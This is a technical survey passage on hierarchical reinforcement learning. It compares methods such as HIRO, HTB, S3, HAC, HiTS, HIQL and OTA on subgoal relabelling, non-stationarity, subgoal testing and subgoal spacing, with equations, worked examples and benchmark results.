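Learning one step at a time creates a new difficulty, because the value of a subgoal depends on how long it will stay in force. Liu and Jing give a toy case in which one subgoal earns a point per step and the manager then switches to another that earns nothing. The first subgoal is worth 2 with two steps left and 1 with one step left. A network that doesn't receive the number of steps left must output the same value in both cases, and even the best compromise, 1.5, is off by half a point each time.

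HTB therefore learns a separate value for each number of steps n until the manager's next decision. Leaving out the task's goal and the end of the episode, the update is

$$Q_n(s,g,a)=\begin{cases}\mathbb{E}\big[r+V_{n-1}(s',g')\big] & \text{if } n>1\\[4pt] \mathbb{E}\big[r+\gamma V_c\big(s',\pi^{\text{hi}}(s')\big)\big] & \text{if } n=1\end{cases}$$

$$V_n(s,g)=Q_n\big(s,g,\mu(s,g)\big)$$

Here r is the task reward, s′ is the next state, and g′ is the same target measured from s′. While steps remain, the value continues with the same subgoal. When none are left, the manager (π^hi) chooses a new subgoal and the count returns to c. With c = 10, the fifth step of an interval has six steps left, so it updates V₆ using V₅. The second line is based on what the current worker would do, so the estimate keeps up as the worker changes.

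Nachum and colleagues had used part of this idea in an appendix. They noticed that option-critic has the same stale-data problem when it learns from old experience, and fixed this by giving the value function the primitive action as well as the option. They couldn't get that version to perform reasonably on the ant tasks, and attributed this mainly to the options learning from the task reward alone.

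The update is valid for any recorded action, but the manager needs the value of the action that the current worker would take. At 0 with subgoal +4, the current worker moves by 2, while the record contains only a move of 1. The network has to use other records to estimate the value of moving by 2. To make this easier, HTB splits its estimate into a value shared by all actions and a correction for each action, so evidence about one action also changes the estimates for the others. Liu and Jing tested the split in simulated Reacher tasks, using a version that let the correction take either sign. For actions whose returns they had left out of training, the split reduced the average error from 50.45 to 19.29 in one task and from 8.50 to 1.13 in another.

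HTB still uses relabelled subgoals in its multi-step targets, which add up the recorded rewards until the manager's next decision and get 95% of the weight in training. The other 5% goes to one-step targets, which keep the original subgoal. On Ant Fall, HTB succeeded in 32.8% of episodes after ten million steps, compared with 9.6% for Liu and Jing's own implementation of HIRO. The gap of 23.2 percentage points has a 95% interval of 8.8 to 39.2 over five paired runs. Without the one-step targets, HTB's success fell to 13.6%, so the 5% weight on the original subgoal seems to matter a good deal on this task.

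On Ant Push, HTB averaged 14.0%, with an interval from 0.0 to 32.4%, and HIRO averaged 0.0%. Liu and Jing calculated the interval by resampling the five runs, so its lower end can be zero only if HTB failed completely in at least three of them.

The same experiments give mixed evidence on relabelling. Turning it off lowered HTB's success from 32.8% to 24.4% on Ant Fall and from 14.0% to 0.8% on Ant Push. On the Reacher tasks, 60 of 64 combinations of task, method and weighting did better without it, and in one of them HTB's success rose from 32.4% to 96.1%. Evidently, whether HIRO's relabelling helps depends on the task and on what else the manager learns from.

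### Why HIRO's scores differ so much between papers

Nachum and colleagues reported 66% success for HIRO on Ant Fall. That is twice HTB's score and nearly seven times HIRO's score in Liu and Jing's comparison. *S3* includes another 2026 rerun of HIRO, with a similarly low score.

| | Original (2018) | Liu and Jing's rerun | Rerun in *S3* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant Fall | 66% | 9.6% | 5.9% |
| Ant Push | 92% | 0.0% | 13.4% |
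| Ant Maze | 99% | not included | 79.0% |
| Training steps | 10 million | 10 million | 5 million |
| Runs | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Policy scored | best during training | at 10 million steps | after training for 5 million steps |

Reporting only the best policy explains some of the gap. Nachum and colleagues tested each agent on 50 episodes every 50,000 steps, or 200 times over ten million steps, and their table gives the result for the best policy found. An agent whose true success rate stayed at 9.6% throughout would, by luck alone, score between 20% and 25% in its best test, which is still far below 66%. Real agents also get better and worse during training, so picking the best policy raises the reported score further.

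The software differs too. Liu and Jing wrote their version in PyTorch and say it isn't an exact reproduction. It shares many settings with the original, including the buffer sizes, the decision interval and the number of candidates, but its worker uses a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99. A reward 50 steps away keeps about 8% of its weight with a discount of 0.95 and 61% with 0.99. Their agents also can't observe the movable block, although two of the tasks depend on pushing it. Nachum and colleagues list the observations as positions, velocities, the time and the target's location, but don't say whether these include the block.

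The hidden block also weakens the theoretical case for HTB on these tasks. HTB's one-step update assumes that the observed state and the action determine the distribution of what happens next. That assumption fails if the ant is walking east and the observation omits a block in its path. Liu and Jing say that their guarantee holds only approximately here.

The rerun in *S3* trained for half as long, which may have lowered HIRO's scores, although Nachum and colleagues say that their agents needed only a few million steps to perform well. The Ant Fall score is 5.9% with a standard error of 5.9 points. An average of five success rates can equal its standard error only if four of them are zero, so one run must have succeeded about 30% of the time while the others never did. Results vary so much between runs that five are too few to estimate the average reliably.

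HTB's 32.8% is therefore no evidence that it is worse than the original HIRO, nor is HIRO's 9.6% evidence that the original score was wrong. The fairest available comparison is between HTB and HIRO within one codebase, and it favours HTB on Ant Fall. But neither rerun came close to HIRO's original scores on the two tasks where relabelling was supposed to matter most, so the original ablation deserves some caution. All these figures are task scores, which don't measure how reliably workers reach their subgoals.

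### Choosing subgoals with predictable outcomes

*S3* leaves the records alone and tries to make the manager's outcomes more predictable in the first place. A separate network learns to predict where the worker will be after c steps, given the starting state and the subgoal. It outputs a mixture of bell curves, so it can represent two distinct outcomes, such as a block that slides into place and a block that jams. The manager's reward then includes a term based on the *potential*

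$$\Phi=-\beta\,\operatorname{tr}\operatorname{Cov}(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)$$

which is lower when the predicted landing points are more spread out. The constant β sets the strength of the effect. The manager receives the change in Φ from one decision to the next, and over an episode these changes largely cancel out, so the extra reward is supposed to guide learning without changing which policy is best.

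S3 succeeded in 37.4% of Ant Fall episodes, compared with 5.9% for HIRO. It is built on HRAC, which already restricts the manager to nearby subgoals, and HRAC alone scored zero on Ant Fall. On Ant Push and Ant Maze, the differences between S3 and HRAC were well within the error margins. The paper's explanation is that predictability matters most where a small error is irreversible, as when the block falls into the wrong place.

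A predictable worker can still miss its subgoal. If it always stopped exactly two units short, the spread would be zero and the manager would receive no penalty. The paper mentions the squared distance between the landing point and the subgoal as another possible penalty, which would count that miss, but the experiments use the spread.

It does include some direct evidence of where the worker goes. For Ant Push, it plots a subgoal and the worker's landing points at three stages of training. At first the points are widely spread, and some fall in an area where a push would permanently block the route. By the last stage they are close to the subgoal and outside that area. The plots show single examples from one task and give no average distance. Like Bortkiewicz and colleagues' histograms, they don't show whether the worker improved or the subgoals became easier.

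## What happens if the manager is trained as if its worker were perfect?

HIRO rewrites the manager's records to suit the current worker, and has to do so again whenever the worker changes. HAC (Hierarchical Actor-Critic) rewrites them to suit a perfect worker, one that would reach every subgoal reachable within the step limit. A perfect worker wouldn't change, so these records don't go out of date. This lets Levy and colleagues train all the levels of a hierarchy at once, without waiting for the lower ones to become competent. The drawback is that the manager learns partly from events that never happened.

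### Records without misses

Levy and colleagues explain the method with a toy robot that has to reach a yellow flag. The manager sets a subgoal, and the worker has at most five actions to reach it. The robot starts at s₀ and the manager sets the subgoal g₀, but the worker is still learning and runs out of actions at s₁ instead. The manager then sets another subgoal from s₁. After five subgoals, the robot is at s₅, still short of the flag.

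A plain record of the first decision would read "from s₀, requesting g₀ led to s₁". HAC stores a *hindsight action transition* instead, in which the state the robot reached replaces the subgoal the manager requested:

$$(s_0,\; g_0,\; -1,\; s_1)\;\longrightarrow\;(s_0,\; s_1,\; -1,\; s_1)$$

The record contains the starting state, the subgoal, the reward and the final state. The reward is −1 because the robot isn't at the flag, and would be 0 if it were. The record would be the same if the manager had requested s₁ and a perfect worker had gone there.

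*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning With Timed Subgoals* (Gürtler, Büchler and Martius, 2021) proves that such records stay valid no matter how the worker changes, as long as a subgoal specifies the full state. This holds because the relabelled subgoal is then the same as the final state.

HIRO and HAC correct subgoals differently. In the earlier example on a line, HIRO changed the stored subgoal from +4 to +2.5, which would take the current worker to about 2, where the old worker had stopped. HAC would change it to +2, which would take the current worker only to 1.5. HAC's record is therefore inaccurate for the current worker and will become accurate only if the worker learns to reach its subgoals.

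The toy robot never touched the flag, so all its rewards are −1. HAC therefore adds *hindsight goal transitions*, which apply hindsight experience replay at every level. If s₅ replaces the flag as the goal, the manager's last decision, from s₄ to s₅, earns a reward of 0. The worker's fifth action likewise becomes a success if s₁ is treated as its goal. Each level therefore gets at least one successful record from every sequence of actions, even in an episode where no goal was reached.

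### Why distant subgoals go unvalued

Every subgoal in these records is a place that the robot reached in five actions or fewer. The flag is further than that from s₂, so no record shows the manager requesting it from s₂. The manager's Q-network still estimates a value for that request, but no record corrects the estimate. If the estimate happens to be high, training pushes the manager towards requesting the flag. The worker has never practised reaching anything so far away, and may behave erratically. When it misses, the program relabels the attempt with the place where the robot stopped, so the estimate for the flag stays high.

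When Levy and colleagues trained three-level agents with hindsight alone, the upper levels always learned to set subgoals that the level below couldn't reach in time, and the estimated values of those subgoals were high.

HierQ, the version for small, discrete problems, avoids the difficulty by storing its values in a table and starting every entry very low. A subgoal's value then stays low until the agent has reached it. This doesn't work with a neural network, where training on one subgoal can raise the estimates for others.

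### The price of a miss

HAC's remedy is *subgoal testing*. For 30% of subgoals, the levels below act without exploration noise. If the worker still misses, the program adds a record with the subgoal that the manager actually requested, a reward of −5 and a discount of 0. For example, the manager requests a distant subgoal g₂ from s₂, and the robot gets only as far as s₃. The program stores both of these:

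| Record | Subgoal | Reward | Final state | Discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight action | s₃ | −1 | s₃ | γ |
| Failed test | g₂ | −5 | s₃ | 0 |

The zero discount leaves the value of s₃ out of the estimate for g₂. This is deliberate, because s₃ is where the current worker stopped, and a later worker might stop elsewhere. But the −5 alone then has to reflect how bad it is to miss g₂.

*Hierarchical Actor-Critic*, a February 2018 draft by Levy, Platt and Saenko, explains why the penalty must be at least as large as the step limit. Suppose the robot can reach the flag with four subgoals. Ignoring discounting, that route is worth −3, since the first three subgoals earn −1 each and the last earns 0. If the penalty for a miss were only −1 and no later rewards were counted, an impossible subgoal would have a higher value than the route to the flag.

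If a fraction p of the training samples for a subgoal are failed tests, its learned value is roughly

$$Q \approx (1-p)\,Q_{\text{hindsight}} + p\,(-5)$$

Levy and colleagues distinguish three cases. When even a perfect worker would need more than five actions, failed tests are the only samples, so the value falls to −5. When the current worker can already reach the subgoal, there are no failed tests and the value comes from hindsight. The remaining case is a subgoal that a perfect worker could reach but the current one can't. If hindsight gives it a value of −3 and one sample in ten is a failed test, the learned value is

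$$0.9 \times (-3) + 0.1 \times (-5) = -3.2$$

This is a small deduction for a subgoal that the worker misses whenever the program tests it. Suppose another route takes one more subgoal, but the worker can reach every subgoal on it, and the route is worth −4. The manager would still prefer the subgoal worth −3.2, and would switch only if failed tests made up more than half of the samples. Levy and colleagues intend most samples to come from hindsight, so that the manager can learn good routes before the worker can follow them. But in the meantime the manager may keep setting subgoals that its worker can't reach.

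They argue that failed tests will usually be a small share, because every decision produces a hindsight record and only some produce a failed test. But for a subgoal that the worker keeps missing, the share could be much higher than one in ten. If the manager requests that subgoal 40 times and the program tests 12 of those attempts, all 12 penalties count against it, while the 40 hindsight records describe the places where the robot stopped. The subgoal gets favourable evidence only when the robot happens to reach it, or stops close enough for the network to generalise.

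The same subgoal can also look good in one episode, when the robot reaches it by chance, and bad in the next, when the robot fails to reach it during a test. Levy, Platt and Saenko (2018) acknowledge this conflict in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight*. They believe the contradictory records average out in the short term and matter less as the worker converges, but they don't test this separately.

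Gürtler and colleagues object to the zero discount because it can make an early failure look better than a late one. Suppose the robot reaches three subgoals, at −1 each, and then fails a test at −5. The total is −8, whereas requesting an impossible subgoal immediately gives a total of −5. In HAC the network can't output a value below −5, so the two choices would look about equally bad. Gürtler and colleagues removed that lower bound in their own version and kept a normal discount after a failed test, so the return from a miss is the penalty plus whatever follows. The estimate then depends again on where the current worker stops, which the zero discount was meant to prevent.

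### Why the tests switch off the noise

The worker's ordinary attempts are a poor test of what it can do. Outside the tests, a fifth of its actions are completely random and the rest have Gaussian noise added. In the simulated robot tasks, a three-level agent has ten attempts at each subgoal, and the chance that all ten actions avoid the random draw is

$$0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$$

An attempt that uses all its allowed actions has about an 89% chance of including at least one random action, compared with 20% for an attempt that needs only one action. Penalising the manager for every missed subgoal would count much of this randomness against distant subgoals.

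Levy and colleagues tried a version that penalised every missed subgoal, and it performed significantly worse than HAC. They think this was probably because the upper levels learned to set subgoals that were too close. The manager then needs more subgoals to complete the task, and longer sequences take longer to learn.

### How well HAC performed

Levy and colleagues compared agents with one, two and three levels in grid worlds and in four simulated robot tasks: swinging a pendulum upright, moving a robot arm to a point, walking an ant to a target in the open, and walking an ant to a target through four rooms. In a three-level agent, the middle level is the worker of the level above it and the manager of the level below. If each of the lower two levels gets ten attempts to reach a subgoal, one subgoal from the top can cover up to 100 actions.

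In every task, three-level agents did better than two-level agents, which did better than single-level agents. The comparison is reasonably fair because the single-level agent also used hindsight experience replay. Levy and colleagues averaged results over 50 trials for each grid world and at least seven for each robot task. They show success rates as learning curves and don't give the numbers in the text.

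On a row of nine squares, again over 50 trials, the companion paper from 2018 reports that an agent with three levels came close to a 100% success rate after three episodes, while ordinary Q-learning took eight. The third level helped in six of the seven tasks in the companion paper. In the February draft, the exception was picking up a rod and placing it, a task that the final paper doesn't include. The claim that an extra level always helps may therefore depend on which tasks are included.

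Two-level HAC also significantly outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the robot arm and the ant in the open. But HIRO doesn't use hindsight experience replay at either level, which is a serious handicap when the reward is −1 everywhere except at the goal. The experiment compares two complete systems, so it can't show whether assuming a perfect worker is better than correcting for the current worker's behavior.

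Other researchers have had mixed results with HAC. *Learning Functionally Decomposed Hierarchies for Continuous Control Tasks with Path Planning* (2020) adopted all three of its techniques and found them effective. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (2023) tried HAC on the game *Breakout* and on a robot that pushes objects. When subgoals specified the full state, the worker could hardly ever reach them, and neither level learned anything. In *Breakout*, giving each level its own object to control (the ball, then the paddle) also failed, because HAC applies hindsight after a fixed length of time. The best version found for the game had two levels, with the manager setting the ball's velocity.

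These are all results at the task, not reach rates.

### Rewards collected on the way

A hindsight record changes the subgoal but can't change the route the robot took. This doesn't matter for the toy robot, because its manager gets −1 for any subgoal that doesn't bring the robot to the flag, whichever route it took. It does matter if rewards lie along the route, because two routes to the same subgoal can then give different returns. Liu and Jing give the example of two policies that reach the same subgoal after collecting total rewards of 1 and 10.

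In HIRO's apple-gathering task, an untrained ant might wander, pick up ten apples by accident and stop at (3, 2). HAC would record that requesting (3, 2) earns the manager a reward of 10. A perfect worker would take the direct route, because it is rewarded for reaching the subgoal, and might collect only one apple. The record would then overstate the manager's reward, even though it has the ant's final position right.

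Levy and colleagues themselves say the manager's reward should depend only on the state reached and the goal, because without a model of the environment nobody knows which path a perfect worker would have taken. So the objection doesn't reveal a mistake in HAC, but it does mean that HAC isn't a general solution to non-stationarity, since it excludes any task that penalizes energy use or damage along the way. Liu and Jing's own method, HTB, keeps such penalties in the reward by learning from single steps.

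Even without rewards along the way, the restriction affects what the manager learns. The manager receives −1 for each subgoal, whether the worker takes one action or five to reach it, so it minimises the number of subgoals, which doesn't always minimise time.

### When the worker always falls short

The manager can learn how far its worker falls short from HIRO's relabelled records, but not from HAC's hindsight records. In the line example, the worker starts at 0 and covers three quarters of the distance to its subgoal, so it reaches 3 when the manager requests 4. HAC stores this as "requesting 3 led to 3". If the manager then requests 3 from the same starting point, the worker stops at 2.25.

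Testing detects the problem but doesn't show how to correct it. With a tolerance of 0.25, the requests for 3 and 4 both fail and incur the penalty. Only subgoals at most 1 unit away pass, because the shortfall on longer moves exceeds the tolerance. The penalties therefore push the manager towards short moves, even though a request for 4 would reliably take the worker to 3.

Whether this is a defect depends on what the subgoals are used for. A HAC manager has no incentive to exaggerate its subgoals, so they are easier to interpret as places the agent should go. But anyone using them to predict where this worker will stop would be wrong every time. *S3* argues more generally that hindsight methods treat only the symptoms of non-stationarity. *Strict Subgoal Execution* records failed attempts as failures instead of turning them into successes.

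The size of the penalty matters as well. Bortkiewicz and colleagues warned that a large one teaches the manager to set easy subgoals that make no progress. With a penalty of 5, the manager in the earlier example accepted an extra subgoal only if failed tests made up more than half of the samples. If the designer raised the penalty to 20, and let the network output values that low, the threshold would be

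$$p > \frac{1}{20-3} \approx 0.06$$

The manager would then choose the longer route to avoid a subgoal that had failed in only 6% of the samples.

Levy and colleagues reply in the companion paper that overly cautious subgoals earn lower rewards, so they are less likely to be part of an effective policy. This holds when the penalty is proportionate to the reward lost by using an extra subgoal, as in HAC, but much less so when the penalty is 20. In the February draft, Levy and colleagues report that the penalty worked as intended, because the upper level they trained shifted to more conservative subgoals that the worker could reach. They don't report how often the worker then reached them.

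### Subgoals with an arrival time

The proof that hindsight records never go out of date assumes that a subgoal specifies the whole final state. In practice, a subgoal usually specifies only the part that the agent controls, such as the position of its body, so the records can go out of date if something else in the environment moves.

A robot might have to step from a ledge onto a moving platform that arrives at step 12. Early in training, the worker takes 12 steps to reach the ledge, so the platform is there when the robot arrives. Later the worker takes only seven steps, and the robot reaches the ledge before the platform does. The manager's plan has stopped working because the worker has become better at reaching its subgoal, but in HAC's old record the platform is still beside the robot at the ledge. *On Semi-Markov Suboptimality in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which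 still counts HAC among the state-of-the-art methods, likewise describes HAC's relabelling as a remedy for static environments.

Gürtler and colleagues address this with HiTS, whose manager sets a target state and the number of steps after which the worker should be there, such as "the ledge, in 12 steps". The number counts down at every step, and the worker gets a reward of 1 if it is within tolerance of the target when the count reaches zero, and 0 otherwise. A worker that reaches the ledge after seven steps therefore has to stay there or return by step 12. When the count runs out, the manager sets a new subgoal whether or not the worker succeeded.

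When the worker misses its target, HiTS replaces the target with the state the worker reached, as HAC does, but leaves the time unchanged. The time needs no correction because the worker stays in control for exactly as long as the manager specified. If the platform moves independently of the robot, the elapsed time determines the platform's position, or the probability of each position. Gürtler and colleagues prove that in this case the hindsight records are consistent with a completely stationary environment.

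The independence assumption fails when a robot hits a tennis ball, since the racket changes the ball's course. Gürtler and colleagues argue that such contacts are brief, and that the manager can learn to set a subgoal for the moment of contact. The assumption then holds between contacts. HiTS also keeps HAC's penalties for failed tests, and Gürtler and colleagues acknowledge that these penalties bring back some non-stationarity.

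### What HiTS achieved

Gürtler and colleagues compared HiTS with their own version of HAC, using the same underlying learning algorithm for both and tuning the settings of each. Most results average 30 runs. On Platforms, where the agent must start a platform moving at the right moment, HiTS reached a success rate of about 86%, while HAC stalled at around 40%. Bortkiewicz and colleagues later obtained almost the same figures with the original tolerances. Some HAC runs found a solution, but it usually deteriorated quickly as the worker kept learning. Giving HAC more subgoals per episode raised its success rate only to about 50%.

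Adding a clock to HAC's states and subgoals made it perform worse on Platforms. The worker kept pursuing a subgoal after the requested time had passed, until it had used up its allowed actions, and this disrupted the timing of everything that followed.

In Tennis2D, a robot arm has to return a ball to a chosen area. HiTS succeeded about 40% of the time within 20 million steps, with large differences between runs. HAC returned a small fraction of the balls at first, then got worse after about 1.5 million steps. Gürtler and colleagues attribute the decline to the worker getting better at reaching subgoals, which made it too fast for a short sequence of them to produce precisely timed movements.

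HAC also did badly on Drawbridge, where a ship has to wait for a bridge to open. Gürtler and colleagues explain that a fast worker uses up its subgoals too soon, so the manager can't make it wait. This can't fully explain the failure, since Bortkiewicz and colleagues got HAC to succeed there almost every time by tightening the tolerance.

Timing its subgoals doesn't seem to make HiTS worse in static environments. It outperformed HAC on two of the three static tasks that Gürtler and colleagues took from Levy and colleagues. It also learned to catch a ball in a cup slightly faster than an agent without a hierarchy, even though this task breaks the proof's assumptions. The cup influences the ball through a string, and the reward depends on the cup's state.

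A timed subgoal commits the agent until its time runs out, even if something unexpected happens. *Emergency action termination for immediate reaction in hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2022) therefore adds a rule for ending a subgoal early. The paper attributes most of HiTS's efficiency to hindsight action relabelling, which HAC also uses.

Gürtler and colleagues also tested the worker by itself. They started the tennis robot's arm in one fixed position, gave the worker the same timed subgoal 100 times, and measured how much the joint angles varied between attempts. At least for this subgoal, the angles varied very little close to the deadline, when the position matters for the reward, and more in the middle of the movement. The plot shows the spread of the angles rather than their distance from the target, so an arm that stopped in the same wrong position every time would also show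 little variation near the deadline.

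## How far apart can subgoals be before the worker fails?

In HiTS, every subgoal comes with the number of steps the worker has to reach it. Most managers set no such number, so a subgoal could be 5 steps away or 500. The *subgoal spacing* is the number of steps a competent worker would need to reach the subgoal from its current state. Steps are a better measure than straight-line distance when walls force a detour.

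The spacing at which workers fail probably varies. In the long mazes where researchers have looked for the cause of failure, the manager often fails before the worker does, because it has to estimate which of two places is closer to a goal that may be thousands of steps away.

### Spacing and the decision interval

The decision interval, c, doesn't determine how far away the subgoals are. Suppose the manager picks a new spot every 10 steps, always 40 steps ahead of the ant. A perfect worker covers only a quarter of the distance before the manager replaces the subgoal, so its reach rate is zero even though the ant makes the best possible progress. If the manager kept each spot in place until the ant arrived, the same worker would reach all of them.

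Director's manager picks a new subgoal every 8 steps but often chooses one more than 8 steps away. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) introduced SHARSA, a more extreme case. SHARSA's manager learns to propose states 25 or 50 steps ahead, but the published algorithm picks a new one before every action, so the worker never has to reach any of them. DHRL (Lee and colleagues, 2022) also gives the manager and worker separate horizons.

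In HAC the two quantities are linked, because the manager sets its next subgoal only when the worker reaches the current one or runs out of attempts. An experiment that changes "the horizon" may therefore change the number of decisions, the worker's deadline, the spacing between subgoals, or all three.

### What wide and narrow spacing cost

Subgoals that are farther apart are harder for the worker to reach. Park and colleagues point out that the right action for a distant goal can depend on the layout of the whole environment. For a nearby goal, knowing the direction may be enough. Discounting also weakens the learning signal over longer distances if the worker is rewarded only on arrival.

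When subgoals are close together, the manager has to make more decisions, and any of them can be wrong. Klissarov and colleagues make the related argument that, in planning, a model of longer behaviours accumulates less error because it is applied fewer times over the same period.

An illustration with assumed numbers shows how these two costs combine. A task takes 200 steps, and the manager divides it into legs of k steps each. The worker reaches a subgoal k steps away with probability exp(−(k/50)²), and each of the manager's decisions is right with probability exp(−0.01), or about 99%. If every leg has to succeed, the chance of completing the task is

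$$P(k)=\left[e^{-(k/50)^2}\,e^{-0.01}\right]^{200/k}=e^{-0.08k\,-\,2/k}$$

| Spacing k | Manager's decisions | Worker's reach rate | Worker succeeds on every leg | Manager is right every time | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 99.96% | 0.923 | 0.135 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 40 | 99.0% | 0.670 | 0.670 | 0.449 |
| 10 | 20 | 96.1% | 0.449 | 0.819 | 0.368 |
| 25 | 8 | 77.9% | 0.135 | 0.923 | 0.125 |
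| 50 | 4 | 36.8% | 0.018 | 0.961 | 0.018 |

The best spacing between subgoals is 5 steps, and spacings of 1 and 25 are equally bad for opposite reasons. With a spacing of 1, the worker almost never misses a subgoal, but the manager has 200 chances to make a mistake.

More generally, if the worker's range is L (50 in the example) and the manager's error rate is m (0.01), the best spacing is L√m. Doubling the worker's range to 100 increases the best spacing to 10 steps and raises task success to 0.67. With the range still at 50, cutting the manager's error rate to a tenth reduces the best spacing to under 2 steps, because each extra decision adds less risk of error. The length of the task affects how likely the agent is to finish, but not the best spacing.

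The trade-off in subgoal spacing depends on the square in the worker's formula. If the reach rate were exp(−k/50), the worker would complete all its legs with probability exp(−4) at any spacing, and the widest subgoals would always be best. There is a trade-off only if the reach rate falls faster with distance than it would under a constant risk of failure per step.

The calculation also leaves out recovery. Suppose the worker gets a second try at each missed subgoal, with the same chance of success and no new decision from the manager. Task success at k = 25 then rises from 0.125 to about 0.62, and the best spacing moves from 5 steps to about 12. This assumes that failures are independent, but an ant that has fallen on its back will probably miss again, so a second try would help little. If one common cause produced all the misses in an episode, the worker would complete all eight 25-step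 legs 78% of the time instead of 13.5%. The calculation therefore shows why an intermediate spacing can be best, but it can't give the best spacing for a real agent.

### What happened when researchers changed the interval

In FuN, c sets how many steps ahead the manager's direction is supposed to hold, normally 10, and isn't really a decision interval. When Vezhnevets and colleagues cut c to 1, FuN's scores fell, but by less than in their other ablations. They suggest that even at this fine time scale, a manager can give the worker useful information about the game. The evidence is learning curves, and because a direction has no length, the test can't show how far away a subgoal can be.

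Numbers of steps are hard to compare between systems because 10 steps can cover quite different amounts of behaviour. On Atari, the program repeats each action for 4 frames, so 10 steps cover 40 frames of the game. In another experiment, Vezhnevets and colleagues took agents trained this way, removed the repetition, and compensated by raising c to 40 and stretching the manager's memory by the same factor. After more training, these agents clearly outperformed agents trained without repetition from the start.

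The most careful sweep of the interval comes from Nachum, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Why Does Hierarchy (Sometimes) Work So Well in Reinforcement Learning?* They split HIRO's c into two settings, which are normally both 10:

- the number of steps covered by each record the manager trains on
- the number of steps a subgoal stays in force while the agent collects experience

The experiments varied one parameter at a time on Ant Maze, Ant Push, and two tasks in which the ant pushes a small block to a target. The subgoals specified only a change in the ant's position on the floor. Each setting got five runs of 10 million steps.

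For the manager's records, the only clear difference was between 1 step and more than 1. Longer records were crucial on Ant Maze and Ant Push, but once they covered more than one step, making them longer brought no consistent gain. The time a subgoal stayed in force made no visible difference on Ant Maze. On the other three tasks, longer times tended to work better, though agents with a new subgoal at every step often still made some progress. (The 2019 paper attributes most of the benefit of hierarchy to better exploration.)

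These results show little about how far a worker can go, because Nachum and colleagues deliberately kept changes in the interval c from affecting the worker's training. Normally, a shorter interval means that subgoals change more often in the worker's training records, so the researchers rewrote those records as if the subgoal never changed. The manager could also still set nearby or distant subgoals at every interval. The sweep therefore uses task success to measure how the interval affects the manager and exploration.

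### Subgoals a fixed number of steps ahead

Subgoal spacing is easier to control in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset of recorded behaviour. For any moment in a recorded trajectory, the researcher can use the state k steps later as the subgoal.

HIQL, which Park, Ghosh and colleagues introduced in 2023, works this way. It learns a single value function V(s, g), which estimates how many steps it takes to get from state s to goal g, discounted and with a minus sign. Both levels then imitate the recorded data, but they give more weight to the parts that made progress. For a trajectory that passes through states s_t and s_{t+k}, the weights are

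$$w_{\text{manager}}=\exp\!\big(\beta\,[V(s_{t+k},g)-V(s_t,g)]\big)$$

$$w_{\text{worker}}=\exp\!\big(\beta'\,[V(s_{t+1},s_{t+k})-V(s_t,s_{t+k})]\big)$$

The manager learns to propose s_{t+k} if moving there brought the agent closer to the final goal. The worker learns to repeat the recorded action if it brought the agent closer to s_{t+k}. The constants β and β′ control how strongly progress counts.

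The spacing here is the number of steps, k, that the recorded agent took to reach the state. The agent may have taken an indirect route, so k is an upper limit on how many steps a competent worker needs.

Researchers often test these methods on OGBench, a 2025 benchmark with simulated mazes and robot-arm tasks. The mazes are medium, large or giant, and the agent can be a simple point, an ant or a humanoid robot with 21 joints. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps for the ant and up to 4,000 for the humanoid in the giant maze. The "navigate" datasets contain long journeys by a noisy expert, the "stitch" datasets contain only short trips that the agent has to join together, and the "explore" datasets contain low-quality wandering.

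### Which level fails first in a long maze?

Ahn, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Option-aware Temporally Abstracted Value for Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, tested HIQL's manager and worker separately. After training HIQL on eight maze tasks, they kept the worker but replaced the manager with a program that knew the maze and always set the subgoal at the centre of the next cell on the shortest route to the goal. HIQL succeeded less than 20% of the time on many of the tasks with its own manager, but the same worker succeeded about 90% of the time with these *oracle subgoals*.

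This is strong evidence that the manager was the main problem, since the worker could walk well enough to get through the maze when something else chose the route. But the next cell was always close by, so the experiment doesn't show how the worker would do with subgoals two, four or eight cells away. The program also recalculated the route from wherever the agent was, so the agent could usually recover after missing a cell. The 90% is therefore a success rate for the whole task, and the worker's rate of reaching individual cells could have been higher or lower.

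Ahn and colleagues traced the manager's failure to the value function. They collected near-optimal trajectories of 250 to 2,000 steps and checked HIQL's value estimates along them. The estimates closely matched the true values near the goal but became erratic farther away, where a state closer to the goal often got a lower value than one behind it on the trajectory. A manager that learns from such estimates will sometimes choose subgoals that lead away from the goal.

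A short calculation shows how fragile the manager's comparison is. With HIQL's reward of −1 per step, the correct value of a state d steps from the goal is

$$V^*=-\frac{1-\gamma^{d}}{1-\gamma}$$

For the humanoid, Ahn and colleagues use γ = 0.995 and k = 100. Suppose the goal is 2,000 steps away and the manager considers a subgoal that would bring the agent 100 steps closer. The correct values of the current state and the subgoal are −199.991 and −199.985, a difference of about 0.006. An error of 0.003% in either estimate could reverse the comparison.

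The worker has to judge whether one action brings it closer to a subgoal 100 steps away. The correct difference is γ⁹⁹, or about 0.61, which is a hundred times larger. Although the worker's comparison concerns a single step, it is easier because the worker's target is much closer than the manager's.

Closer subgoals would make the manager's comparison even harder. With k = 25 instead of 100, the difference shrinks from 0.006 to about 0.001. The illustration with assumed numbers gave the manager the same error rate at every spacing, so it probably made narrow spacing look better than it is.

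### Better values for the manager

The remedy of Ahn and colleagues is called OTA, for option-aware temporal abstraction. When it trains the manager's value function, each update jumps n recorded steps instead of one:

$$V(s_t,g)\;\leftarrow\;-1+\gamma\,V(s_{t+n},g)$$

The reward is now −1 per jump, and the estimate stops at the goal if the agent reaches it in fewer than n steps. (The actual update also favours the better outcomes in the data, as HIQL's does.) With n = 20, a goal 2,000 steps away is 100 jumps away. The correct difference for the same 100-step subgoal grows from 0.006 to about 3.1, and information about the goal needs to pass through only a twentieth as many updates.

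The designers could also have enlarged the difference without any jumps, by raising the discount to γ^{1/n}. Ahn and colleagues tried this on four datasets. The table gives success rates in per cent, with standard deviations. The last two columns show how often the value function ranked the later of two states above the earlier one when they were k steps apart on a near-optimal route.

| Dataset | HIQL | HIQL, higher discount | OTA | Correct order, HIQL | Correct order, OTA |
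|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large, explore | 4 ± 5 | 3 ± 3 | 75 ± 16 | 75% | 97% |
| Ant, giant, stitch | 2 ± 2 | 0 ± 0 | 37 ± 6 | 91% | 94% |
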